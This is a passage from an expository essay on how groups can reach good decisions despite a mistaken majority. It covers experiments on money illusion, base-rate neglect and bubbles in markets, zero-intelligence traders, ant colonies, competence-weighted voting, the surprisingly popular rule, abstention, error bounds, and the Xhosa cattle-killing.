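### Expecting others to be irrational

Under strategic complements, people may act on an error they don't make themselves because they expect others to make it. In an earlier pricing game in which prices were complements, Fehr and Tyran cut the amount of money by two-thirds, which should have lowered the average price from 18 to 6. Prices adjusted fairly quickly in groups that saw payoff tables in real terms. They took much longer to fall in groups that saw the same payoffs multiplied by the average price, so that high prices came with large numbers.

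To test whether the players themselves were confused, the researchers had some of them play with three computers instead of three people. These players knew the computers would respond optimally, and prices adjusted quickly with either kind of table. Few players had much trouble with the tables, but many apparently expected other people to. As in pluralistic ignorance, the damaging belief was about others in the group.

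Fehr and Tyran report that money illusion reduced the human groups' income by roughly 50 per cent while prices were out of equilibrium. That figure depends heavily on the game's payoffs. In their later experiment they deliberately made wrong predictions expensive, and they cautioned against putting much weight on the absolute size of the losses.

Prices in both games eventually reached the new equilibrium. A third game had two stable equilibria, one with low prices and one with high. Everyone earned more in real terms at the low prices, but the payoffs looked larger at the high ones. Groups that saw real payoffs soon settled on the low prices, while those that saw the inflated figures moved slowly but steadily towards the high prices.

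Several players in those groups saw the problem and charged very low prices for a few rounds, hoping the others would follow. They lost money and eventually gave up. When people played the game with rational computers, nearly all learned to reach the better equilibrium. With human partners, each player earned the most by charging a high price as long as the others did. A group can therefore stay at the worse equilibrium even after all its members understand that it is worse. They would have to agree to cut their prices together, since anyone who cuts first loses money.

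### Markets in which most traders misjudge the odds

Camerer notes in *Do Markets Correct Biases in Probability Judgment?* that economists have often expected markets to correct individual irrationality. If most traders undervalue something, the few who know better can profit by buying it, which drives up the price. Ganguly, Kagel and Moser (2000) tested this in *Do Asset Market Prices Reflect Traders' Judgment Biases?* with traders who tended to ignore base rates (how common something is in general).

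The traders bought and sold shares in an imaginary company. A share paid 500 francs if the company succeeded and 50 if it failed, and then became worthless. In one version, the company had a 15 per cent chance of success. An analyst who was right 80 per cent of the time then predicted whether it would succeed.

Out of 100 companies, 15 succeed. The analyst correctly predicts success for 12 of them and wrongly predicts it for 17 of the 85 that fail. When the analyst predicts success, the chance that the company will succeed is therefore 12 in 29, or about 41 per cent, and a share is worth about 236 francs. Someone who ignores the base rate puts the chance at 80 per cent and the value at 410 francs. The traders wrote down their estimates before each round of trading, and most were closer to 80 per cent than to 41. Sixteen rounds of trading did not correct the error.

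In another version, the company had an 85 per cent chance of success, which reversed the direction of the mistake:

| Base rate of success | Analyst predicts | Correct value | Value if base rate ignored | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | success | 236 | 410 | nearer the mistaken value |
| 15% | failure | 69 | 140 | nearer the mistaken value |
| 85% | failure | 314 | 140 | nearer the correct value |
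| 85% | success | 481 | 410 | between the two |

The traders who used the base rate had more influence when they valued the shares more than the others did. Fehr and Tyran explain that every trader had enough cash to buy all the shares in the market but started with only two. A few careful traders could therefore bid up a price that was too low. But if two of ten traders were careful, they would own only four of the 20 shares. Once the other eight had bought those four at an inflated price, the careful traders could no longer push the price down. Moser, Ganguly and Kagel (1994), in *The effects of biases in probability judgments on market prices*, had already expected bias to be harder to remove when the biased traders had the highest expected payoffs.

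Short selling would give the careful traders more influence. A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and later returns a share to the lender, along with any dividend paid in the meantime. In the first row of the table, a careful trader could borrow shares, sell them for 400 francs each, expect to owe about 236 francs in dividends on each, and repeat this until the price fell. Ganguly and colleagues did not allow short selling, so their markets do not test whether it would have corrected the price.

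How the experimenters presented the problem also mattered. In another version, Ganguly and colleagues replaced the company with balls and bingo cages but kept the probabilities the same. Traders gave the base rate more weight, and prices followed the highest valuation much less closely. A limit on selling is therefore only part of the explanation.

Brian Kluger and Steve Wyatt measured how many rational traders a market needs, using a puzzle based on an American game show hosted by Monty Hall. A prize is hidden behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two doors to show that it is empty, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins whenever the first choice was wrong, which is two times in three. In many experiments, 70 to 80 per cent of people stay with their first choice.

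Kluger and Wyatt had people trade two assets, one of which included the right to switch and was worth twice as much as the other. Markets of six traders usually got close to the correct prices if at least two of the six understood the puzzle. One may not be enough because a lone rational buyer only has to outbid the others slightly, whereas two will bid against each other and push the price up. This is the clearest case here of a minority correcting a group's outcome. But only a quarter of the markets had two such traders, and prices were wrong when nearly everyone misunderstood the puzzle.

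### Bubbles

The shares in Ganguly and colleagues' experiment lasted one round, so nobody could profit by reselling them later. When traders can resell an asset, one who knows it is overpriced may still buy it if she expects the price to rise further. Traders' actions then become strategic complements, and rational traders can help push the price away from its true value.

During the South Sea bubble of 1720, the price of a British trading company's shares soared and then collapsed. Hoare's Bank knew that the shares were overvalued but bought them anyway, and it earned more in two years than in the previous 20. In a survey of American investors, half thought that the stock market was overvalued in the last two years of the 1990s boom, but only a quarter of that half expected it to fall.

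Bubbles also occur in the laboratory when everyone knows what an asset is worth. In a 1988 experiment by Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams, people traded an asset that paid a random dividend in each of 15 periods. The experimenters told them its expected value, but prices typically rose far above it and crashed towards the end. At times, the price was higher than the largest total the asset could still pay.

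A minority of experienced traders can prevent price bubbles. Martin Dufwenberg and colleagues mixed newcomers with people who had already been through two bubbles, and prices stayed close to the expected value when at least a third of the traders were experienced. In another experiment, by Lucy Ackert and colleagues, nine traders each started with two units of the asset and could sell up to five more short. Bubbles became smaller and less common, and the average price came very close to the expected value. This supports the idea that short selling helps, although the traders' mistake was different from base-rate neglect.

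### Markets with zero-intelligence traders

Market rules can sometimes produce many of the results that economists usually attribute to rational traders. After the stock market crash of 1987, the economist Shyam Sunder taught a course at Carnegie Mellon University in which students wrote trading programs. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that the students wanted to compete against a program of his. He and a colleague, Dhananjay Gode, wrote one whose strategy took a single line of code. A buyer offered a random price between zero and what the item was worth to it, and a seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200.

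Twelve copies of this program traded in a double auction, a market in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place when the two meet. They achieved about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, almost exactly as much as human traders. Gode and Sunder, who named the programs "zero-intelligence" traders, spent months looking for a mistake in their software and found none that explained the result. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), they conclude that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure.

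A one-sided auction shows how random bids can produce a good result. Suppose a seller has one item that is worthless to him, and three buyers value it at $100, $80 and $30. The greatest possible gain is $100, and a lottery would produce an average gain of $70. If each buyer bids a random amount up to their own valuation and the highest bid wins, the first buyer gets the item 58 per cent of the time, the second 38 per cent and the third 4 per cent. The average gain is about $90 because buyers who value the item more tend to bid more, even though none of them has a strategy.

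Sunder describes how particular rules raise the minimum expected efficiency of random traders. Without a price system, the minimum is zero. It rises to 75 per cent if traders must honour their offers and the best offer takes priority. Letting sellers as well as buyers name prices raises it further, to 81 per cent.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute two parts of Gode and Sunder's original claim. Gode and Sunder thought that prices converged on the equilibrium, but Gjerstad and Shachat found that prices fluctuated about five times as much as in markets with human traders. They also deny that the ban on bidding above one's own valuation is part of the market's rules. An auctioneer can require buyers to have enough money to pay, but does not know what the item is worth to each of them. Only the buyers can make sure they don't pay more than that,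 which takes some rationality. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* similarly finds that these "zero-intelligence" traders are more rational than their name suggests.

The example with three buyers supports this objection. If all of them bid at random between zero and $200 regardless of their valuations, each would be equally likely to win. The average gain would fall to $70, the same as in a lottery, and the winner would often pay too much. The auction does better than the lottery only because buyers know what the item is worth to them and refuse to pay more.

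Zero-intelligence traders have no strategy, but they also have no false beliefs about value, so they are not a mistaken majority. Ganguly and colleagues also used a double auction, and their traders' shared mistake often affected the price. Sunder reports that in some asset markets, computerized traders with biased rules of thumb reached the same equilibrium as perfectly rational ones. A double auction can therefore tolerate some biases, but it cannot be relied on to remove all of them.

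### Choices by ant colonies

Ant colonies can avoid an error that their members make individually. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) studied *Temnothorax* ants, which choose a new nest site collectively. They gave isolated ants and whole colonies a difficult choice between two sites, sometimes with an unattractive third site, or decoy, nearby.

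Suppose one site is darker, the other has a narrower entrance, and ants like both features. A decoy that is nearly as dark as the first site but has a much wider entrance might make the first look better by comparison, although its presence should not affect which of the two is better. In the experiment, isolated ants changed their preference between the two sites depending on the decoy, while colonies kept the same preference with or without it.

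This was a systematic error, so averaging cannot fully explain why it disappeared. Sasaki and Pratt hypothesized that colonies avoid the error by dividing the decision among many ants, none of which makes the whole choice.

One way this could work is for each ant to visit a single site and recruit others faster if the site is good. Suppose the number of ants at one site grows by 20 per cent every ten minutes and the number at another by 15 per cent. Starting from equal numbers, the first site will have about two-thirds more ants after two hours. The colony could then choose the first site without any ant comparing the two, so the decoy would have no comparison to distort.

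The experiment tested whether choices were consistent, but not whether they were correct. The method also works only for errors that arise from comparing options. The water committee could copy the ants by asking each member to rate just one proposal on a fixed scale. That might stop a bad third proposal from changing how members rank the filter and the new pipes. But if all the members believe the lead comes from the river, whoever rates the filter will still rate it too highly.

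## Voting rules that can overturn a mistaken majority

When three members of the water committee blame the river for the lead and two correctly blame the pipes, a simple majority vote gives the wrong answer. A rule that always chose the minority's answer would get this case right, but it would be wrong whenever the majority was right. To improve on majority voting, a rule needs information beyond the votes, such as how reliable each member is or how members expect the others to vote.

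### Weighting votes by competence

Suppose the lead is equally likely to come from the pipes or the river, and the members err independently. Call those who blame the pipes group *A* and those who blame the river group *B*. If the pipes are the source, everyone in *A* is right and everyone in *B* is wrong. The probability of this vote is then *p* for each member of *A* multiplied by 1 − *p* for each member of *B*, where *p* is that member's competence. If the river is the source, *p* and 1 − *p* change places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds in favour of the pipes:

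Odds = (product of *p*/(1 − *p*) over *A*) ÷ (product of *p*/(1 − *p*) over *B*)

The committee should choose the pipes if the odds are above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so this happens when

Σ log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) over *A* > Σ log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) over *B*

The best rule is therefore a weighted vote in which each member's weight is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Lloyd Shapley found it independently. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that the rule is the same as naive Bayes, a standard statistical method for combining independent clues.

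The weight is zero for someone who is right half the time and negative for someone who is right less often. If a member is right 40 per cent of the time, her vote for the river is therefore evidence for the pipes, and it counts as much as a vote for the pipes from a member who is right 60 per cent of the time.

With natural logarithms, the weights in a group with competences of 0.9, 0.65 and 0.65 are 2.20, 0.62 and 0.62. The two weaker members' weights add up to 1.24, so the strongest member always decides the outcome. The group is then right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent under majority voting. If the other two were each right more than 75 per cent of the time, they would outweigh the strongest member when they agreed.

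Following the best member isn't always the best rule. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, describe a group of five with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Majority voting is right 87.7 per cent of the time, either of the two strongest members alone 90 per cent, and the weighted vote 92.7 per cent. Under the weighted vote, the two strongest members decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. The weights don't have to be exact, since giving each of the two strongest members three times the weight of each of the others has the same effect.

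Competence weights can also reverse a vote. If all five members of a committee are right only 30 per cent of the time on a certain kind of question, their majority is right about 16 per cent of the time. Since all the weights are negative, the weighted rule picks whichever option gets fewer votes, and it is right about 84 per cent of the time. But setting these weights requires someone to know that the members are usually wrong, and the members are unlikely to know it themselves.

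### Who judges competence

One way to estimate a member's competence is from their track record. Shapley and Grofman suggest this for tasks such as predicting whether the price of gold will rise the next day, where the answer soon becomes known. But many economists didn't expect the banking crisis of 2008 to cause a major recession, and their good records on other questions would have given their votes positive weights.

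Where there is no record, colleagues can rate each other. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a judge with competence *pⱼ* who estimates an expert's competence *pₑ* as

*pⱼpₑ* + (1 − *pⱼ*)(1 − *pₑ*)

This is the probability that the two of them agree, because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. The formula gives these estimates:

| Judge's competence | Estimate for an expert with 0.9 | Estimate for a member with 0.3 |
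|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time can tell the expert from the misled member, but underrates the expert. A judge who is right 40 per cent of the time gives the expert a negative weight and the misled member a positive one. Members who are mostly wrong therefore can't correct the group's votes by rating each other.

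A third method is to count how often each member agrees with the majority. Shapley and Grofman report that this gives a good approximation of the best weights under fairly reasonable assumptions. They also mention that the political scientist Nicholas Miller combined the most common answers on multiple-choice exams into those of an imaginary candidate, who scored well above average. The method works when the most common answer is usually right. In a large group whose majority is nearly always wrong, a member who is right 80 per cent of the time would agree with the majority only about 20 per cent of the time and look incompetent.

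Overestimating a member's competence can also do harm, because the member's weight grows without limit as estimated competence approaches 100 per cent. Raising an estimate from 99 to 99.99 per cent doubles the weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) considers the optimal weights problematic in real life and uses bounded ones instead.

### Members who share a source

The log-odds formula assumes that members err independently. When they don't, Shapley and Grofman propose dividing them into blocs whose errors are linked and treating each bloc as a single voter.

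Suppose three members of the water committee blame the river because of the same laboratory report, and such reports are right 80 per cent of the time. The other two blame the pipes because each ran a separate test that is right 75 per cent of the time. The report counts only once, however many members read it, so the odds of the river against the pipes are 4 to 3 × 3, or 4 to 9. The pipes are therefore the more likely source, at about 69 per cent. If the committee treated all five opinions as independent, it would count the report three times and get odds of 4 × 4 × 4 to 3 × 3, or 64 to 9, in favour of the river. To overturn its majority, the committee doesn't need to know that the majority is wrong, only that the three members relied on the same report.

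Voters' errors can also be linked in ways that no weighting of their votes can correct. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, an opponent can deceive exactly one of three voters, and nobody knows which. If the other two are each right 90 per cent of the time, a majority is right 81 per cent of the time. A unanimous vote must be wrong, because it includes the deceived voter. A rule that follows a two-to-one majority but reverses a unanimous vote is therefore right 82 per cent of the time.

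### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule that doesn't require anyone to assess the voters. It has three steps:

1. Each person answers the question.
2. Each person predicts what percentage of people will give each answer.
3. The group adopts the answer whose actual share of the votes is higher than the average prediction for it.

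They called this answer "surprisingly popular". Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes, probably because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state.

Suppose 60 per cent of people say yes, and 90 per cent would say yes if Philadelphia really were the capital. People know these two figures but don't know which situation they are in, and they start out thinking both equally likely. Each person then treats their own answer as evidence:

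- Someone who says yes is 60 per cent sure that Philadelphia is the capital, since 90/(90 + 60) = 0.6. This person predicts that 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 per cent will say yes.
- Someone who says no puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at only 20 per cent, since 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2. This person predicts that 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66 per cent will say yes.
- The average prediction is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 66, or about 73 per cent.

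Only 60 per cent actually say yes, so "no" is more popular than people predicted, and the rule correctly selects it. The rule doesn't always select the minority answer. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90 per cent would say yes and people would predict about 77 per cent on average, so the rule would select "yes".

The rule works because everyone thinks either situation is possible, so all the predictions fall between 60 and 90 per cent, while the true figure is at one end of that range. In practice, people who know about Harrisburg usually also know that many others don't. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that people with more knowledge "often know other people won't share their information".

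The same calculation would help the people with misleading lead-test kits. When the pipes are the source, 60 per cent of the kits still point to the river, so most users reach the wrong answer even though they reason correctly. But if they understood how the kits behave, they would on average predict that about 74 per cent would blame the river. The rule would then select the pipes, because fewer people would blame the river than predicted.

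Asking people how confident they are doesn't provide the same information. Prelec and colleagues proved this with imaginary versions of two questions, about Philadelphia and about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. They chose the numbers so that both questions would produce the same votes and the same levels of confidence:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
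| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

A rule that uses only votes and confidence has to treat the two questions alike, so it cannot get both right. The predictions differ between the questions, so a rule that uses them can distinguish the two.

The rule can find the right answer even when everyone thinks it is probably wrong. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example whose numbers also work for the lead problem. Suppose everyone initially gives a 40 per cent chance that the lead comes from the pipes. Each person then runs a test that points to the pipes 40 per cent of the time if they are the source and 30 per cent of the time if they aren't. Even someone whose test points to the pipes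 gives them only a 47 per cent chance. But if the pipes are the source and people report their test results instead of their beliefs, 40 per cent will say "pipes", while on average people will predict that about 34 per cent will. The rule correctly chooses the pipes because more people say "pipes" than predicted.

Prelec and colleagues proved that the rule selects the answer best supported by the available evidence, provided people know how common each answer would be in each situation. But the evidence can mislead everyone. If the laboratory switched the labels on its samples and nobody suspects it, the committee's members will vote as they would if the lead came from the river, and the rule will not overturn their vote.

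People can also manipulate the rule if they care which answer wins. In the Philadelphia example, if everyone who answered yes dishonestly predicted 50 per cent instead of 78, the average prediction would fall to about 56 per cent, and "yes" would win because its actual share, 60 per cent, would be higher. Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system that rewards accurate predictions and honest answers. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) adapts the idea to elections in which voters have their own preferences and may vote strategically.

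### Tests of the surprisingly popular rule

Prelec and colleagues tried the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, the diagnosis of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, so the rule could rarely change the result.

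The art study shows how expert opinions can add up to a systematic error. Professionals judged whether works were worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of being right, but the majority had only a 10 per cent chance. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counts that shared knowledge again for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by reducing the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent.

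Predicting future events has been harder. In 2018 Michael Lee, Irina Danileiko and Julie Vi reported that the rule had correctly predicted 174 of 256 American football games when applied to the answers of people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* corrected a coding error and reduced the figure to 170, slightly below the score for simply taking the same people's most common prediction. In one game, 22 per cent of them picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, while the average prediction was that 20 per cent would. The rule therefore chose the Browns, but the Steelers won. Because the rule ignores the size of the gap, two percentage points were enough to override a majority of 78 per cent.

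Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three more tests, with these percentages of correct forecasts:

| Events | Forecasters | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All (students) | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | Best on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
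| 110 US elections | All (online workers) | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| 110 US elections | Self-rated experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| 110 US elections | Best on a knowledge quiz | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | All (mostly fans) | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

The rule came first among people who had shown that they knew the subject, but only narrowly. Among the football quiz's top scorers, it beat the majority by two and a half games, with ties counting as half. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat it in all three tests. There may be no informed minority for the rule to identify, because nobody knows who will win next week's game in the way that some people know the capital of Pennsylvania.

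Later results on factual questions are better. Hosseini and colleagues had 720 people rank sets of four items from geography, film and art. Four items can appear in 24 orders, too many for people to predict how common each would be, so the researchers asked simpler questions, such as which ranking would be the most common. They then applied the surprisingly popular rule to each pair of items. It outperformed conventional voting rules, even when the votes and the predictions were each no better than guesses on their own. But when *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) used the rule to combine answers from language models, it did worse than majority voting.

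Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (*The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, 2025) proposed a version that is easier to explain, which picks the answer whose supporters better predict the group's average opinion. They tested it on data that Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (*Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, 2022) had collected from 89 people. The 50 questions, one for each American state, asked whether the state's largest city was its capital. The majority was wrong on 24 of them and the new rule on two.

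In a further experiment with about 800 people, Zhang and colleagues told some participants which camp had better predicted everyone's estimates. This improved their answers more than being told what the majority thought or which camp was more confident. The same advice helped other participants less when it was presented as the result of a coin toss. A group could therefore use such predictions to inform a discussion as well as to settle a vote, and members may more readily accept a result they had a chance to consider.

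### Letting the less informed abstain

Abstaining gives a member's vote a weight of zero. If one member of a five-member committee is right 90 per cent of the time and the other four vote by tossing coins, the majority is right only 65 per cent of the time. If those four abstain, the committee is right 90 per cent of the time.

Members who do better than chance may also improve the result by abstaining, as the two with a competence of 0.65 would in the group with one stronger member. But abstention is less precise than weighting. In Shapley and Grofman's group of five, the two strongest members disagree 18 per cent of the time. If all three weaker members abstain and a coin toss breaks the tie, the group is right 90 per cent of the time. If one of the three votes and breaks the tie, the group is right 91.8 per cent of the time, compared with 92.7 per cent under full weighting.

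Abstention helps only if members want the same outcome, know how their competence compares with the others', and are willing to leave the decision to someone else. In the committees Elbittar and colleagues studied, many members without evidence voted anyway, apparently because they trusted their hunches. Mistaken members have even less reason to abstain. The students in Morton and colleagues' experiment were as confident when wrong as when right.

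Abstention can even make things worse if unsure members abstain while mistaken members still vote. Suppose four of a group's 11 members firmly believe that the lead comes from the river, three know that it comes from the pipes, and four have no idea. If the last four vote by tossing coins, the pipes win whenever at least three of them vote for the pipes, which is 31 per cent of the time. If they abstain, the river always wins by four votes to three.

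In Rutchick and colleagues' election study, people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable were right more often as individuals than the whole sample (68 per cent against 61), but their majority was slightly less accurate than everyone's (77 per cent against 79). There were only 32 of them, and each forecast 25 of the 110 races, so an average race had about seven of their votes. Restricting the vote to self-described experts helps only if any gain in competence makes up for the smaller number of votes.

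A knowledge quiz was a better guide in the football study, where limiting the vote to the people who scored highest on it raised the majority's accuracy from 54 to 59 per cent. A committee could use a quiz to decide who votes, but if a mistaken majority chooses the questions and marks the answers, it may exclude the people who know better.

### The case for counting heads

Majority voting gives every member the same weight, so nobody has to judge anyone's competence. In the group with competences of 0.9, 0.65 and 0.65, following the strongest member instead of voting raises accuracy from 83 to 90 per cent. But if the group follows the wrong person, its accuracy falls to 65 per cent. Following one member is therefore better than voting only if the group is at least 73 per cent sure of choosing the strongest.

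Simple voting rules can be nearly as accurate as complex ones. In *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions*, Hastie and Kameda compared how well simulated groups fared under nine decision rules. Majority and plurality voting did about as well as rules that demand much more effort, such as averaging every member's rating of every option. Plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins, also matched the rule of choosing the option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. With ten options, the head-to-head rule requires 45 comparisons, while plurality voting requires one vote from each member. The main findings also held in a study with human participants.

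A more recent argument for majority voting starts from bounded rationality itself. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, consider members who sometimes choose the option they have less reason to choose, especially when the evidence is nearly balanced. A member who believes that one of two options is correct with probability *q* votes for it with probability

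1/(1 + *e*^(2λ(1 − 2*q*)))

Here λ measures how rational the member is. When λ is zero, the member is equally likely to vote for either option. As λ grows, the member becomes almost certain to choose the more likely option. With λ at 2.5, someone who is 60 per cent sure of an option votes for it 73 per cent of the time, and someone who is 90 per cent sure votes for it 98 per cent of the time.

The person combining the votes doesn't know how reliable the members' evidence is. Huang and colleagues therefore compare rules by their regret, which is how much worse a rule does than the best rule they could use if they knew that reliability. They look for the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest.

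The lead-test kits illustrate regret, leaving aside noise in the votes. Suppose five members each vote according to their own kit. Because these kits rarely point to the pipes by mistake, the best rule is to choose the pipes if even one member does. This one-vote rule is right about 85 per cent of the time, while majority voting is right only 66 per cent of the time, a regret of 19 percentage points. If the kits instead had the opposite fault and rarely pointed to the *river* by mistake, majority voting would still be right 66 per cent of the time, but the one-vote rule would be right only about half the time, a regret of 34 points. A committee that doesn't know which kits it has is therefore safer with majority voting than with the one-vote rule.

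Huang and colleagues prove that majority voting has the smallest worst-case regret whenever λ is below a threshold that depends on the size of the group. In that case, someone who knows little about the members' evidence has no safer way to count their votes, though the majority may still be wrong. For larger groups of highly rational members, a more complicated rule can do better.

They also found that some noise can help a group. Suppose several experts advise on whether to buy a stock. If its price is going to rise, each has weak evidence against buying, and if it is going to fall, some have conclusive evidence against buying. Perfectly rational experts say "sell" in every case, so nothing can be learned from their votes. With λ at 2.5, an expert with weak evidence says "buy" about 27 per cent of the time, while one with conclusive evidence hardly ever does, so an unusually large number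 of "buy" votes is evidence that the price will rise. In the researchers' stock-market example, the average payoff rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. In a test with the language model GPT-4o-mini, a vote among three or five answers was more accurate when the model answered with some randomness than when it answered with no randomness.

All these results assume that members are equally rational and that their evidence is independent given the truth. If three members of the water committee have read the same mislabelled laboratory report, the theorem gives no reason to trust their majority.

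## Whether a mistaken majority can reach a good-enough outcome

No voting rule can correct every mistaken majority, but a majority that is wrong about which option is best may still choose one that meets the aspiration level. Whether it does depends more on the size of the error than on how many people share it.

### How large an error a group can afford

Suppose a group rates every option and picks the one it rates highest. Let *v* be an option's true value and *r* the group's rating of it, and suppose that no rating is off by more than *e*. If *b* is the best option and *c* is the one the group picks, then

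*v*(*c*) ≥ *r*(*c*) − *e* ≥ *r*(*b*) − *e* ≥ *v*(*b*) − 2*e*

The first and last steps hold because no rating is off by more than *e*, and the middle step holds because the group rated *c* at least as high as *b*. So the group's choice is at most 2*e* worse than the best option, and it is certain to be good enough if the aspiration level is at least 2*e* below the best option's value. This derivation is the author's own.

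Suppose the water committee is choosing between new pipes, which would bring 96 homes in 100 below the legal limit for lead, and the filter with phosphate, which would bring 92. The aspiration level is 90, and the committee's estimates are off by at most 3. It might rate the pipes at 93 and the phosphate at 95, and so choose the phosphate. The majority is mistaken about which policy is better, but errors of at most 3 could not lead it to choose a policy that brings fewer than 96 − 6 = 90 homes in 100 below the limit.

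The committee that blames the river for all the lead makes a much larger error. It expects a filter alone to bring 100 homes below the limit and new pipes to leave the number at 70. The true numbers are 70 with the filter and 96 with the pipes, so *e* is 30 and the guarantee falls to 96 − 60 = 36. The committee chooses the filter, so 70 homes end up below the limit.

A large error does not always lead to a bad outcome, because the bound describes the worst case. If the committee overrated every option by 30, it would still choose the best one. Errors do harm when they differ enough between options to change how the committee ranks them.

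If every member's ratings are within *e* of the truth, any option that even one member puts first is within 2*e* of the best. This bound does not depend on how many members are mistaken. It holds whether the group takes a plurality vote, follows one particular member or follows a member picked at random.

A group that satisfices in Simon's sense takes the first acceptable option. It can allow for errors in its ratings by setting its threshold a little higher than the value it needs. If it needs an option worth 90 and its ratings may be up to 3 points too high or too low, it should hold out for a rating of 93. It can be sure of finding one only if some option is really worth at least 96, because that option may be rated 3 points too low.

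The group has to know *e*, but the members who blame the river don't think their estimates are off by 30. The committee's past forecast errors would be a better guide to *e*, provided the new question is like the old ones.

### The marginalization of irrationality

In 2013, Marwala asked why societies seem to function if people are so irrational. He defines a decision as rational only if it is logical, based on information and optimized. Since people seldom optimize, he concludes that they are fundamentally irrational.

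Marwala gives the example of Masindi, a man with a serious heart problem who visits an astrologer and then a cardiologist. The cardiologist arranges an operation for the next day, and Masindi sees the astrologer again beforehand to improve its chances of success. Marwala calls the whole process irrational, because the astrologer adds nothing to a logical or optimal treatment. But Masindi still has his operation, so the outcome can be good enough if the astrologer's influence stays marginal, which would not be the case if the astrologer told him to swallow a lithium battery.

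Marwala turns this into a procedure with five steps:

1. Collect the information needed for the decision.
2. Outline the process for making it.
3. Classify each step of that process as rational or irrational.
4. Assess whether the irrational steps are marginal compared with the rational ones.
5. If they are, the solution is satisficing. If they are not, it isn't.

In the fourth step, he borrows the signal-to-noise ratio from information theory and divides the power of the rational part by the power of the irrational part. He suggests measuring power by tracing how much each part affects the decision, though he admits this is difficult. When he applies the ratio to a historical case, he counts people instead.

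That case is the Xhosa cattle-killing of 1856–57, in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa. A prophet named Nongqawuse told the Xhosa that if they killed their cattle and destroyed their crops, God would drive the British into the sea. Marwala estimates that 95 per cent of the community obeyed, which gives a ratio of about 0.05. He concludes that there was no chance of a satisficing outcome, and reports that famine and deaths reduced the population from 127,000 to 27,000.

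### The Xhosa cattle-killing

The prophecy came after decades of defeat. Peires (1986) recounts in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* that the Xhosa lost large territories in the frontier wars of 1812 and 1819, and that in 1847 Britain annexed about half of their remaining country as British Kaffraria. During another war, from 1850 to 1853, British troops burned crops and captured cattle. A new governor, Sir George Grey, then appointed magistrates to take over the chiefs' powers.

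Lungsickness, an incurable cattle disease, reached southern Africa in 1853 on a ship carrying Dutch bulls. It killed as many as 100,000 Xhosa cattle. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500.

In April 1856, a teenager named Nongqawuse began to prophesy that the dead would rise and bring healthy new cattle if the Xhosa killed their herds, destroyed their corn and stopped planting. The Xhosa king, Sarhili, believed her and ordered his people to obey. The dead did not rise on the first predicted date, in August 1856, or on several later ones, but the movement lasted until May 1857. Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, estimates that about 85 per cent of adult men took part.

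| | Marwala | Peires |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | 95% of the community | 85% of adult men |
| Unbelievers divided by believers | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Human cost | Population fell from 127,000 to 27,000 | 40,000 starved and at least 40,000 left home |

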